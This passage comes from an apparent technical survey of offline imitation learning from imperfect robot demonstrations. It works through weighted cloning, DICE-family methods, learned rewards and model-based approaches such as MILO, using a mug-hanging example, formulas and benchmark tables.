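Two classifiers estimate the two ratios. An action equally common in the failures and in the pool has a second ratio of 1, so it isn't penalized. This helps because a recording that ends with a dropped mug may still contain a good approach to the mug. In the detailed algorithm, the classifiers score the next state instead of the current state and action. A step from x back to the operator's path therefore gets a high reward immediately, and ILID would similarly select it.

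Training weights each sample by the exponential of this reward divided by 1 − α. Suppose two samples look equally expert-like, but one is ten times as common in the failures as in the pool. With α = 0.5, that sample gets a tenth of the other's weight. With α = 0.9, it gets a billionth, so small classifier errors would dominate the weights.

Adding a bad set raised the method's average score over 18 datasets from 78.8 to 94.1. The bad sets had only 10 trajectories for walking robots and 25 for the hand and kitchen tasks. The largest gain, from 34.5 to 92.1, was on a task of moving a ball with a robot hand. The bad set made little difference where the score was already near expert level. SafeDICE, an earlier method that learns from the bad set and the pool but not from the good set, averaged 19.5.

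These failures were unusually informative, though, because Hoang and colleagues drew them from the same weak dataset that made up most of the pool, so the labels marked the behaviour the learner had to avoid. They also chose α separately for each task. They suggest that a user without labelled failures could draw recordings at random from the pool and label them bad. If only 50 of the 1,000 mug recordings are clean successes, a random draw of 25 would contain about one good recording, so the labels would be mostly right. With a better pool, this would teach the robot to avoid good behaviour.

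### When no recordings are known to be good

Every method so far relies on a few trusted demonstrations, but *Imitating the Imperfect* has none. Its recordings come from several people of unknown skill and are labeled only by who made them.

The method, LEOS-IL, uses differences in skill between demonstrators instead of an expert set. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same two behaviours, one optimal and one suboptimal, in different proportions. Suppose Anna and Ben recorded the same number of samples, and 80% of Anna's and 20% of Ben's are optimal. A classifier that predicts who made a sample should then assign Anna a probability of 0.8 for an optimal sample and 0.2 for a suboptimal one. If the classifier assigns Anna a probability q, the probability that the sample is optimal is therefore (q − 0.2)/0.6.

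Nobody knows the 80% and 20% in advance, so the method starts from random guesses. It fits a scoring model under the current guesses, re-estimates each person's skill as the share of their samples that score above one half, and repeats. If everyone's estimated skill comes out nearly the same, it starts again from new guesses. The model would fit the data equally well if Ben were the skilled one and all the scores were reversed, so the method still needs a little expert input to tell which is right. The researchers had an expert check five samples, and found that checking just one worked nearly as well.

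The policy then practises in the environment with the scores as its reward, and the practice runs help to correct the scoring model. This second stage means that LEOS-IL needs more than fixed data, and it matters most when all the demonstrators are bad at the task. In one test, six simulated demonstrators had between 10% and 90% optimal samples, and the first stage alone classified nearly every sample correctly. In another, they had between 5% and 15%, and only 43% to 79% of the samples labelled optimal after the first stage were optimal. Practice raised this to between 88% and 99.9%.

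When the demonstrators' skill ranged more widely, the policies scored at least twice as high as those from any other method without optimality labels. On three of four robots, they also beat GAIL trained only on the truly optimal samples. That version of GAIL did better on three of the four when all the demonstrators were poor.

The simulated data matched the method's assumptions exactly because every demonstrator mixed the same two policies. Real people differ in style as well as skill. If Anna is left-handed, the classifier will recognise her left-handed movements with near certainty, and the formula will rate them as optimal however clumsy they are. The researchers also treated a fixed share of samples as optimal during practice and set that share to the true average, which a laboratory with 1,000 unsorted recordings wouldn't know.

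## Matching the expert's long-run behaviour from fixed data

ILID and ROIDA identify recoveries with an extra selection rule or an extra value function. Another family of methods starts from the goal of learning a policy whose long-run behaviour matches the expert's, and derives the weights from that goal using only the fixed recordings. Most of these methods, including ContraDICE, have names ending in DICE, for distribution correction estimation.

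### Which visit frequencies are possible

Suppose the operator's 10 demonstrations show only the end of the task, from the moment the mug reaches the rack, while the other 1,000 recordings show whole attempts. The ratio d^E/d^U is then 0 for every step before the mug reaches the rack and high for good steps at the rack. Reweighting the pool by this ratio leaves only steps at the rack. No policy can match that distribution, because every episode starts with the mug on the table.

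The Bellman flow constraint rules out such impossible frequencies. The DICE methods usually treat the task as endless and discount later steps, so step t counts γ^t times as much as the first, with γ slightly below 1. A distribution d over state-action pairs satisfies the constraint if, for every state s,

Σ_a d(s,a) = (1−γ)·p₀(s) + γ·Σ_{s',a'} T(s|s',a')·d(s',a'),

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states and T(s|s',a') is the probability that action a' in state s' leads to s. The left side is how often the robot is in s. The right side adds up the ways to get there, which are to start in s or to arrive from some other state.

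*Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) builds on a known theorem about this constraint. Every policy's state-action distribution satisfies the constraint, and any d ≥ 0 that satisfies it is the state-action distribution of the policy π(a|s) = d(s,a)/Σ_a' d(s,a'). A learner can therefore search over distributions instead of policies, then compute the policy from the distribution it finds.

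The ratio computed from a complete expert dataset doesn't conflict with the flow constraint, since the expert is itself a policy. Conflicts arise when the demonstrations are incomplete or the estimated ratio has errors. Per-sample weighting raises or lowers the weight of each state-action pair independently, but a robot can only be at the rack more often if it more often takes the actions that lead there. Under the flow constraint, raising the weight of a good state therefore also raises the weight of the steps before it.

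### DemoDICE

Kim and colleagues look for the distribution that solves

minimise over d: KL(d‖d^E) + α·KL(d‖d^U), subject to the flow constraint.

The first term pulls d towards the expert. The second, weighted by α > 0, keeps d near the pool, where there are recordings to learn from. Searching over d makes the problem convex, whereas it generally isn't convex in π.

Since log(d/d^E) = log(d/d^U) − log(d^E/d^U), the two KL terms combine, and the problem becomes

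maximise over d: E_d[r(s,a)] − (1+α)·KL(d‖d^U), with r(s,a) = log(d^E(s,a)/d^U(s,a)),

where E_d is the average over samples from d. This is a reinforcement learning problem in which the classifier's log-odds serve as the reward, with a penalty for leaving the pool.

To deal with the constraint, we give each state's equation a multiplier ν(s) and add the equations to the objective. Collecting everything that multiplies d(s,a) gives

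A(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[ν(s')] − ν(s),

where s' is the next state. This has the form of an advantage, with the multiplier ν(s) in the role of the value of state s.

For a fixed ν, the best d is d^U(s,a)·exp(A(s,a)/(1+α)), rescaled to sum to 1. Substituting it leaves a problem in ν alone, called the dual:

minimise over ν: (1−γ)·E_{p₀}[ν(s)] + (1+α)·log E_{d^U}[exp(A(s,a)/(1+α))].

This is one convex minimisation with no opponent to train against. It uses starting states and recorded steps from the pool, and never needs a sample from the policy in training. It has the same solution as the original problem if every state is reachable from the start. Once ν is trained, each sample in the pool gets the weight

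w(s,a) = exp(A(s,a)/(1+α)),

and weighted cloning produces the policy. In practice ν is a neural network, so the convexity holds only for the ideal tabular version.

We can apply this to state x from the previous section, where the gripper has drifted left and the recordings contain 8 recoveries and 12 misses. Suppose the classifier gives all 20 samples the same ratio, so plain weighted cloning steers right 40% of the time. If ν is 3 higher on the operator's path than where the misses lead, then with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05 each recovery weighs exp(0.99 × 3/1.05) ≈ 17 times as much as a miss, and the clone steers right 92% of the time.

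Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, use DemoDICE as one component of a method for transferring skills between robots with different bodies or dynamics. They train it on the first robot, learn a mapping from the second robot's states and actions to the first's, and average the two robots' weights, favouring the set with the smaller estimated error.

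### What the penalty costs

A larger α keeps the policy closer to the data, but the optimal policy is then no longer the expert's. The one-state example from the section on pooling shows the effect. It has a single step, so there is no later state to value, and the weight is the ratio raised to the power 1/(1+α). Suppose, as before, that 30 of the 50 samples have the correct action and a weight of 1.67, and that an imperfect classifier gives each of the 20 wrong ones a weight of 0.3.

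| α | Weight of a correct sample | Weight of a wrong sample | Probability of the correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The first row is ISW-BC, which in the tabular case is DemoDICE with α = 0 and γ = 0. The last row is pooled cloning. If the classifier had given the wrong samples a weight of exactly 0, their weight would stay at 0 for every α, so the harm depends on classifier errors or on an expert who sometimes varies the action.

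The penalty also dampens errors in the ratio, because it raises the ratio to a power below 1. With α = 1, an estimate that is double the true ratio raises the weight by only 41%. Yu and colleagues add that theory for offline reinforcement learning predicts a higher error floor when the penalty is weak. They conclude that the problem lies in the kind of penalty. KL(d‖d^U) is positive even for the perfect policy unless the pool is also perfect, and only α = 0 removes that bias.

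RelaxDICE applies the KL penalty only where d/d^U exceeds a bound β. The policy can then favour good actions strongly but can't go where there is no data. The weights again have an explicit formula. Below β they are proportional to exp(A), as if α were 0, and above β they grow more slowly, as exp(A/(1+α)). In the one-state example, any β of at least 1.67 gives a probability of 0.89 whatever the value of α. RelaxDICE sets β automatically from the largest ratios in each training batch. A variant, RelaxDICE-DRC, reweights the pool by the estimated ratio before measuring the distance from it, and needs β chosen by hand.

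Yu and colleagues tested 22 settings, each with one labelled expert trajectory. For the four walking robots, the extra data mixed expert and random transitions in ratios from about 1:5 to 1:20. The table shows each task's average score across its settings, on a scale where the expert scores about 100. "Ratio weights" means cloning weighted only by the classifier's ratio, which is essentially ISW-BC.

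| Task (settings) | Expert-only clone | Ratio weights | DemoDICE | RelaxDICE | RelaxDICE-DRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (4) | 18 | 2 | 48 | 53 | 56 |
| HalfCheetah (4) | 1 | 3 | 38 | 39 | 43 |
| Walker (4) | 9 | 0 | 51 | 58 | 66 |
| Ant (4) | −8 | 45 | 48 | 67 | 68 |
| Robot hand, hammer (3) | 5 | 0 | 12 | 21 | 22 |
| Robot hand, relocate (3) | 0 | 2 | 37 | 44 | 49 |

RelaxDICE beat DemoDICE in 20 of the 22 settings and averaged 48 overall against DemoDICE's 40. Yu and colleagues report a gain of over 30%, but this figure is based on the better of their two variants in each setting, and they tuned RelaxDICE-DRC with a grid search. On two of the robots, RelaxDICE's scores barely changed as α went from 0.05 to 0.5, while DemoDICE's fell sharply. This result is more useful to a laboratory, because with only recordings there is no reliable way to find out which α works.

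The gap between the ratio weights and DemoDICE is much larger than the gap between DemoDICE and its successor. It also conflicts with the earlier robot tests of weighted cloning, where ISW-BC did slightly better than DemoDICE. On the Ant, Yu and colleagues' ratio weights did no better than no weights (45 against 47), so their classifier probably separated the samples only weakly. DemoDICE can amplify a weak signal because it adds up reward differences over future steps. If the reward is only 0.05 higher per step on the expert's path, the difference in value adds up to 5 when γ = 0.99, and an action that leads onto the path then weighs up to about 150 times as much as one that doesn't. This advantage should shrink as the classifier improves, which may be why ISW-BC did about as well as DemoDICE when half of the pool was expert data.

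### ValueDICE and what its success was due to

The idea of matching long-run behaviour without running the policy came to imitation learning with ValueDICE, from Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*. ValueDICE minimises KL(d^π‖d^E) and has no supplementary data in its basic form. It starts from a standard identity:

−KL(d^π‖d^E) = min over x of log E_{d^E}[exp x(s,a)] − E_{d^π}[x(s,a)].

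The first average uses the demonstrations, but the second would require running the policy. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore write x(s,a) as ν(s,a) − γ·E[ν(s',a')], where the policy picks a'. The discounted sum over an episode is then ν₀ − γν₁ + γν₁ − γ²ν₂ + …, where everything after ν₀ cancels. The second average becomes (1−γ) times the average of ν at the start of an episode, which can be estimated without running the policy. Training is still adversarial, since ν is trained to minimise the objective and the policy to maximise it.

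ValueDICE beat behaviour cloning on simulated robots with one expert trajectory and no interaction. This was surprising because behaviour cloning is already optimal in the worst case for a learner with only demonstrations. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022), from the group that later developed ISW-BC, found that the advantage had little to do with matching the expert's long-run behaviour.

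Without interaction, ValueDICE's objective constrains the policy only on states in the demonstrations. With γ = 0, the cloned policy is one of its optimal solutions, yet ValueDICE with γ = 0 still beat plain cloning in experiments. A related objective sums the absolute differences between the expert's and the learner's distributions. For one trajectory in the tabular case with a finite horizon, the cloned policy is provably the only optimum of this objective. The same is conjectured, but not proved, for ValueDICE with γ > 0.

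The difference in scores came from overfitting. The cloned policies performed well early in training and then got worse. With weight decay, a penalty on the size of the network's parameters, cloning nearly matched the expert, as ValueDICE did. ValueDICE's code already contained a similar regulariser, and ValueDICE performed poorly without it.

One trajectory was enough because these simulated robots start in nearly the same position every time and respond almost deterministically. A cloned policy that starts in a demonstrated state stays on the demonstrated path, and the bound on its error falls from |S|H²/N_E to |S|H/N_E.

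When Li and colleagues kept only every 20th step of 10 expert trajectories, leaving gaps in the demonstrations, ValueDICE failed even though it could also interact with the environment. DAC, an older method that matches the same distributions, still worked. They suspect that ValueDICE failed because it lacks a target network, a slowly updated copy of the value function that stabilises training.

This criticism doesn't apply directly to DemoDICE, because the pool contains actions and next states away from the expert's path. But it weakens comparisons that lack a well-regularised clone. The expert-only clones in Yu and colleagues' tests scored at most 18 on the walking robots, also with one trajectory each. Those tasks may have been harder, since the same group's later expert-only clones averaged only 38% in the ISW-BC experiments. Anyone testing a DICE method should still tune the clone's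 weight decay first.

Kostrikov and colleagues also proposed using other data by mixing the same small share of it, 10%, into both the policy's distribution and the expert's, then matching the two mixtures. Matching them exactly still recovers the expert's policy, because the mixtures are equal only if the original distributions are equal, although Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) argue in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* that mixing removes this guarantee. However, mixing always shrinks the KL divergence, so a policy can score well on the mixed objective while it is still some way from the expert.

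### When the expert data has no actions

A video of a person hanging mugs shows states but no motor commands. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, adapt the DICE approach to this case. Their method, SMODICE, tries to match how often the expert visits each state, d^E(s). The actions have to come from the supplementary data, so they minimise an upper bound that includes it:

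KL(d^π(s)‖d^E(s)) ≤ E_{d^π}[log(d^S(s)/d^E(s))] + KL(d^π(s,a)‖d^S(s,a)).

Minimising this bound is the rewritten DemoDICE problem with α = 0 and a state-only reward of log(d^E(s)/d^S(s)), so the same dual, weights and cloning step follow. The two sides of the bound differ by the average KL divergence between the policy's actions and the recorded actions in the same state. Minimising it therefore pulls the policy towards whatever the novices did, even with perfect estimates. The theory also assumes that the supplementary data covers every state the expert visits.

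SMODICE can learn from an expert with a different body, as long as the expert and the learner share the relevant state, such as the mug's position. It can also learn from examples of success alone, such as photographs of mugs on the rack, which it treats as data from an expert that reaches the goal in one step.

Anyone implementing SMODICE should train the classifier with expert states as positives and use log(c/(1−c)) as the reward. The formulas printed in the paper give the reward the opposite sign.

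Different behaviours can have the same state frequencies. For example, putting a mug on the rack and taking it off pass through the same positions in opposite order. *LobsDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) therefore matches pairs of consecutive states. In the tests in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, LobsDICE did marginally better than SMODICE.

Both methods are fragile when steps are missing from the recordings. Suppose a logging fault deletes the step that starts in state s'. The previous step still has s' as its next state, so ν(s') appears in the dual only once, inside exp(r + γν(s') − ν(s)). Lowering ν(s') always lowers the objective, so training pushes ν(s') towards minus infinity, and the weight of the previous step falls to zero, however good that step was. Neural networks partly hide the problem because they give similar states similar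 values. The same argument may explain why ValueDICE fails on demonstrations with gaps.

TAILO, the method in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, does without the value function. It trains a classifier on states, takes R(s) = log(c/(1−c)), and gives step i of a recording the weight

W = Σ_j γ^j·exp(1.25·R(s_{i+j})),

where the sum runs over the states that actually followed. With γ = 0.998, a step 100 steps before the expert-like part of a recording still gets 82% of the credit. The classifier trains twice. The first round identifies the 80% of recordings that look least like the expert, and the second uses only those as negatives.

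The tests removed one step in every 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 from a pool of 200 expert trajectories and a million random steps. TAILO stayed stable throughout, while the value functions of SMODICE and LobsDICE often diverged. With no steps removed but only 40 expert trajectories in the pool, TAILO beat both methods on four walking robots and roughly matched the better one on a maze and a kitchen task. TAILO needs a pool that contains expert-like trajectories, or at least long stretches of them. Like ILID, it also credits lucky outcomes.

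Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets*, remove the classifier instead. They argue that it overfits when there are few expert states or many dimensions, and that its errors build up in the value function. Their method, DILO, also matches pairs of consecutive states, since the next state reveals most of what the missing action did. It mixes supplementary data into both sides of the match, as ValueDICE does, and applies a flow constraint to the pairs. The dual is then a single minimisation over a function V(s,s'), which measures how useful it is in the long run to move from s to s'. Training V requires only sequences of three consecutive states. DILO then learns the policy by cloning the supplementary data with weights exp(τV(s,s')), where τ is a constant.

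Each method in the next table received one expert trajectory without actions, except behavioural cloning on all the data, which used the recorded actions. The scores are averages over four walking robots, six robot-hand datasets and two kitchen datasets.

| Supplementary data | Clone of all data | ORIL | SMODICE | DILO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random + 200 expert trajectories | 10 | 54 | 104 | 105 |
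| Random + 30 expert | 10 | 24 | 45 | 93 |
| Mediocre + 200 expert | 67 | 39 | 54 | 93 |
| Mediocre + 30 expert | 60 | 36 | 46 | 68 |
| Robot hand | 60 | 2 | 2 | 105 |
| Kitchen | 44 | 0 | 42 | 44 |

SMODICE performs as well as DILO when the non-expert data is random and the expert's share of the pool is large. It falls behind when expert trajectories are scarce or the other data is mediocre, and on mediocre data it does worse than cloning all the data. Classifier errors could explain this, since mediocre walking looks more like expert walking than random movement does.

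DILO's advantage was larger still with camera images. Given 50 expert recordings and no expert trajectories in the supplementary data, it lifted a block in 76% and 94% of trials on two datasets, compared with 21% and 40% for SMODICE. Moving a can was harder, and DILO succeeded in only 25% and 15% of trials. Sikchi and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on an air hockey table. DILO hit a moving puck back in 9 of 10 attempts and SMODICE in 4, while cloning with actions inferred from consecutive states never hit it back. Cloning did as well as DILO where the motion was simple and the demonstrations covered the table well.

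### Biased gradients

Sun and colleagues argue that ValueDICE's gradient estimates are biased, and most of their objection also applies to DemoDICE and SMODICE. Training uses small random batches, which give a correct gradient on average only if the objective is a plain average over samples. The KL versions fail this condition in two ways. They take the logarithm of an average, and the logarithm of a batch average does not, on average, equal the logarithm of the true average. They also need the expected value of the next state inside an exponential, but the dataset contains only one next state for each step.

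Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledged both biases when they published ValueDICE. Correcting the first with moving averages made a negligible difference in their tests. They did not correct the second because a single next state was enough for good results. Yu and colleagues give the same reason for not correcting it in RelaxDICE, whose objective has no outer logarithm, and point out that this bias exists only if the dynamics are random.

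That reply holds for the simulated robots, which are nearly deterministic, but not for a laboratory where mugs slip. In the askew-mug example from the previous section, the data contain 50 regrasps (90% success) and 950 flicks (10%). Suppose ν is 6 higher back on the operator's path than with the mug on the floor, and ignore γ and α. The correct weights average over outcomes first, so a regrasp gets 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and a flick 0.6. Each regrasp then weighs exp(4.8), or about 120 times as much as a flick, and the clone regrasps 86% of the time. The single-sample version weights each recording by its own outcome, so a lucky flick counts as much as a successful regrasp, and the clone regrasps only 32% of the time, as with ILID.

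SoftDICE, by Sun and colleagues, avoids the logarithm and the exponential by replacing KL with the earth mover's distance, which compares the two distributions through the averages of a smooth function f. The objective uses only plain averages of f, so small batches give unbiased gradients. Sun and colleagues report that SoftDICE recovers the expert's policy from one demonstration and learns from fewer samples than ValueDICE. The one-demonstration result is weak evidence that gradient bias mattered, since cloning with weight decay can also nearly match the expert from one demonstration.

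Another error in the cancellation trick comes from assuming that episodes never end. If an episode stops at step T, the last term doesn't cancel, and its size is proportional to γ^T. For the mug robot's 200 steps and γ = 0.99, γ^T is about 0.13. The correction is to mark the final step so that nothing after it counts.

Replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, as SMODICE and DILO can, removes the outer logarithm. The weight then grows in proportion to the advantage instead of exponentially, and drops to 0 for poor actions. This limits the influence of a lucky outcome, but some bias remains because a nonlinear function is still applied to a single next state. Chi-squared is not reliably better in practice. With SMODICE, KL did much better on three of the walking robots, while chi-squared did better on the Ant and kitchen tasks.

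When a task has random outcomes, a more direct remedy is to train another network to predict the average of ν(s') for each state and action, then exponentiate the prediction. The network can only average over outcomes if the pool contains several similar attempts at the same action. The mug laboratory has these for flicks but barely for regrasps.

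## Learning a reward or a model of the environment from the extra data

Most of the mug laboratory's 1,000 extra recordings show failures, which weighted methods are mainly designed to ignore. But these recordings also show what actions lead to, and a learner can use that information without running the robot. It can label every recorded step with a learned reward and run reinforcement learning on the labelled data, or it can learn a model of the dynamics and train the policy in simulation.

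### Labelling the recordings with a learned reward

ORIL, whose classifier appeared in the section on estimating the ratio, takes the reward route. Żołna and colleagues train the classifier on states, attach its output R to every step of the demonstrations and the extra recordings, and then run offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset. A critic network learns the value function Q(s,a) by fitting

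Q(s,a) ≈ R(s') + γ·Q(s',a'),

where s' is the recorded next state and a' is an action that the current policy picks there. The policy then clones a recorded action only if its Q is higher than that of an action the policy would pick itself.

The equation computes the value of each step from the value of the next, so value can pass from one recording to another. When a novice brings the mug neatly to the rack and then drops it, the critic still assigns a high value to the approach if someone else's recording passes through the same position and succeeds.

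Like the value function in ROIDA, the critic averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes. In the askew-mug example, where a careful regrasp usually works and a flick usually fails, a policy trained with an accurate critic would clone all 50 regrasps, including the five that failed, and none of the flicks.

The filter matters because it restricts the policy to recorded actions. Żołna and colleagues also tried an offline version of GAIL that combined a learned reward with an ordinary actor-critic learner, which lets the policy choose any action with a high critic value. This version's returns were close to zero.

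On four simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images, ORIL's returns were roughly 20% to 100% higher than those of the cloned policies. Each task had 8,000 episodes, and 161 to 298 of the successful ones served as demonstrations. On an insertion task with a fixed set of 189 demonstrations, ORIL's return rose to expert level as the researchers added unlabelled episodes. On nine other control tasks, most with fewer than ten demonstrations, ORIL was clearly best on five, level with pooled cloning on three and behind on one.

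These gains came from mixed data that included many good episodes. The researchers also doubled the dataset for four of the tasks by adding episodes from weak policies only. ORIL's score rose by 10% on one task, stayed the same on another, and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. Pooled cloning got worse on all four, by as much as 37%. So bad data hurts ORIL much less than it hurts cloning, but there is little sign here that it helps ORIL.

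ORIL also depends on a good classifier, which may be why it failed on the robot-hand and kitchen tasks when Sikchi and colleagues tested it with a single expert trajectory.

### Simpler rewards

Later work tests rewards that don't need a classifier. The simplest is the negative distance to the nearest expert state, so states closer to a demonstration earn more. This rule has no trained model that could memorise the demonstrations. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) compared it with optimal transport, which matches all the states of a recording to all the states of a demonstration at the lowest total distance. The paper also tested a version of each rule that accounts for timing. The timed nearest-state rule cuts the demonstration into consecutive segments and compares each step only with the segment at the same point in the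 task.

For each dataset, the researchers used one trajectory as the demonstration and deleted all the rewards. The table shows average scores, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. IQL and ReBRAC are offline reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Source of the reward | Walking robots, IQL | Walking robots, tuned ReBRAC | Mazes, IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 79 | 88 | 65 |
| Optimal transport | 74 | 84 | 64 |
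| Optimal transport with timing | 77 | 84 | 64 |
| Nearest expert state | 75 | 84 | 67 |
| Nearest expert state with timing | 79 | 84 | 64 |
| None (cloning all the data) | 50 | 50 | 17 |

The choice of rule makes little difference, and none with the tuned learner. Reinforcement learning is much better than cloning on the mazes, where a robot has to combine pieces of different routes. On eight robot-hand datasets it hardly beats cloning, even with the true rewards.

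Dong and colleagues point out that papers in this area often claim to match the true rewards but test only with IQL. With ReBRAC, policies trained on the true rewards still score about four points higher. Most of that gap comes from HalfCheetah, and the choice of demonstration may explain it, because the "expert" was the best trajectory in the dataset, which in a mediocre dataset is itself mediocre. Rewarding a policy for staying close to that trajectory doesn't encourage it to do better, whereas the true rewards allow it to. For a laboratory, a greater concern is that the researchers chose ReBRAC's settings by each policy's actual score, which nobody can measure from recordings alone.

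Timing matters more when there are several demonstrations. As the number rose from 1 to 20, scores fell for both rules that ignore timing and held steady for both that use it. With more demonstrations, a state is more likely to be near some expert state from the wrong stage of the task. The mug laboratory has 10 demonstrations, so it should use a timed rule. Timed rules, however, assume that everyone works at about the expert's speed. If a novice takes twice as long as the operator, the segment rule compares the novice's step 100 with the operator's step 100, which is much further into the task, so it underrates a slow but correct recording.

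*From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) measures similarity with two networks instead of a distance. One network is random and fixed, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on expert transitions only. The second network predicts these outputs poorly on unfamiliar transitions, so its error can serve as a reward signal.

All of these rules assume that resembling the expert is the same as doing well. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *PROF* that this oversimplifies the reward. They have a language model write reward functions as code from a description of the task and one expert trajectory. Their method ranks these functions by how well they agree with the expert's preferences, without running the robot or training a policy, and the language model revises them. For the mug robot, the code could check whether the mug is on the rack, which is closer to what the laboratory wants than matching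 the operator's arm positions.

### Practising in a learned model

The other approach is to fit a dynamics model to the extra recordings and play the adversarial game inside it. The policy can then visit simulated states that no demonstration contains, and the model predicts what happens there. For state x, where the gripper has drifted to the left, the 12 misses are as useful for fitting the model as the 8 recoveries, because the model has to predict where both actions lead. The game then penalises the policy for ending up away from the operator's states.

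The policy may exploit the model's mistakes. If three novices swept the mug along the table and by luck it ended up beside the rack each time, the model would predict that sweeping always works, and a policy that sweeps would look excellent in simulation.

MILO, by Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, deals with this by making the policy pay for uncertainty. It has three steps:

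1. Fit a model P̂ of the dynamics to the extra data, along with an error estimate σ(s,a). For each pair, σ must be at least the total difference between the predicted and the true next-state probabilities.
2. Define a penalty b(s,a) = H·min(σ(s,a), 2), which is large where the data is thin.
3. Solve

min over π, max over f: E_{π,P̂}[f(s,a) + b(s,a)] − E_{D_E}[f(s,a)].

This is the usual adversarial game with a cost f instead of a reward. E_{π,P̂} is the average over the steps that π takes in the model, and E_{D_E} is the average over the demonstrations. In the tabular case, σ is roughly proportional to √(|S|/N(s,a)), where N(s,a) is the number of times (s,a) occurs in the data. With 3 recorded sweeps and 50 regrasps, the penalty for sweeping is about four times the penalty for regrasping.

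### The bound, and why covering the expert's path suffices

With high probability, MILO's imitation gap is at most

8H²·E_expert[min(σ(s,a), 1)] + 2H·√(log(2|F|/δ)/(2n_E)).

Here E_expert is the average over the expert's state-action distribution, |F| is the number of candidate cost functions, n_E is the number of expert state-action pairs and 2δ is the probability that the bound fails. The left term is the error from an imperfect model, which goes to zero as the extra data grows if that data covers what the expert does. The right term is the sampling error of the demonstrations, which grows only linearly with the horizon.

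The model needs to be accurate only along the expert's path, even though the policy can go anywhere in it. A model error at one step can change the cost of the rest of the episode by at most about H times the size of the error. The penalty at each step is at least that large, so in the penalised model, errors can make a policy look worse than it is but not better. The learned policy minimises the penalised objective, so it scores at least as well on it as the expert's policy. The expert's policy scores well if the model is accurate where the expert goes, because its behaviour in the model then matches the demonstrations and it incurs almost no penalty. The argument requires the expert's policy to be among the candidate policies and the true cost to be among the candidate costs.

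Weighted cloning needs the same kind of coverage, since the extra data doesn't improve the ISW-BC bound if the coverage coefficient is infinite. ISW-BC also needs a classifier that separates good samples from bad ones, which MILO doesn't need because it learns only the dynamics from the extra data. MILO's offline term is also an average over the expert's behaviour instead of a worst case, so an expert action missing from the extra data adds to the bound only in proportion to how often the expert takes it.

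When states are described by real numbers, the same state-action pair almost never occurs twice. Chang and colleagues therefore extend the result to models in which the next state is a linear function of known features plus noise. In these models, the extra data has to cover the directions in feature space that the expert uses, not the expert's exact states and actions. Data from a novice who never moves at exactly the operator's speed can still be used to learn what the operator's movements would do.

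Chang and colleagues compare their result with an older cloning bound of order H²·√(log|Π|/n_E) and conclude that the extra data removes a factor of H. Foster and colleagues' newer analysis weakens this conclusion by showing that, for a deterministic expert and a network shared across time steps, cloning's bound is also linear in H and shrinks as 1/N_E instead of 1/√n_E. Cloning therefore has a better guarantee than MILO unless demonstrations are scarce.

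The bound's numbers are not useful as forecasts. For the mug robot, with 1,000 candidate costs and δ = 0.05, the expert term is about 21 of the 200 steps if we treat the 2,000 expert samples as independent, which they aren't. Reducing the offline term to 20 steps would require an average σ of about 0.00006. In the tabular case, each state-action pair would then need on the order of 100 million visits multiplied by the number of states in the task.

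Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) independently reached similar conclusions in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, for transition probabilities that are linear in d known features. Their algorithm, PGAP, subtracts the uncertainty from the estimated value of each action. Its gap to the expert is made up of an optimisation error that shrinks with more training rounds, the sampling error of the demonstrations, and the model's uncertainty along the expert's path. They also prove a lower bound showing that, apart from factors such as H and √d, no offline algorithm can make better use of the extra data in the worst case.

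Their result also suggests how much extra data is enough. If the extra data covers the expert's path, the bound is of order H²d^(3/2)/√N_S + H^(3/2)d/√N_E, ignoring logarithms. With only the demonstrations, it is H²d^(3/2)/√N_E, so extra data can shrink the bound by at most a factor of √(Hd). Ignoring constants, the extra data's term is the smaller one only when N_S exceeds H·d·N_E, which for the mug robot is 2,000 recordings per feature. The laboratory has only 1,000 recordings, but with d = 10 they would still cut the bound to about an eighth of its expert-only value.

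### How MILO does in tests

A neural network doesn't come with a guaranteed σ, so Chang and colleagues train several networks from different random starting points and use their largest disagreement about the next state as the penalty. The networks tend to agree on inputs similar to much of their training data and to differ elsewhere, but they can still agree on a wrong answer. The practical version also adds a cloning loss on the demonstrations to stop the policy from straying during training.

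The tests covered five simulated robots, each with one million extra samples from policies that earned between 25% and 66% of the expert's return. There was very little expert data, in one case 100 state-action pairs. MILO came close to the expert on three of the five robots and beat expert-only cloning, pooled cloning and ValueDICE on all five. On the other two, the Walker and the Humanoid, it reached expert level once it had one trajectory's worth of expert samples.

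The researchers drew these pairs at random from 100 expert trajectories because cloning can do well on these robots with one complete trajectory. But 100 pairs scattered over many episodes give a learner more information about where the expert goes than 100 consecutive steps would, and a laboratory would normally have complete recordings. The comparison also leaves out weighted cloning.

To measure how much coverage matters, Chang and colleagues repeated the tests with data from weaker policies. The table shows the return as a fraction of the expert's.

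| Robot | Original extra data | Data from policies about half as good | Data from a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

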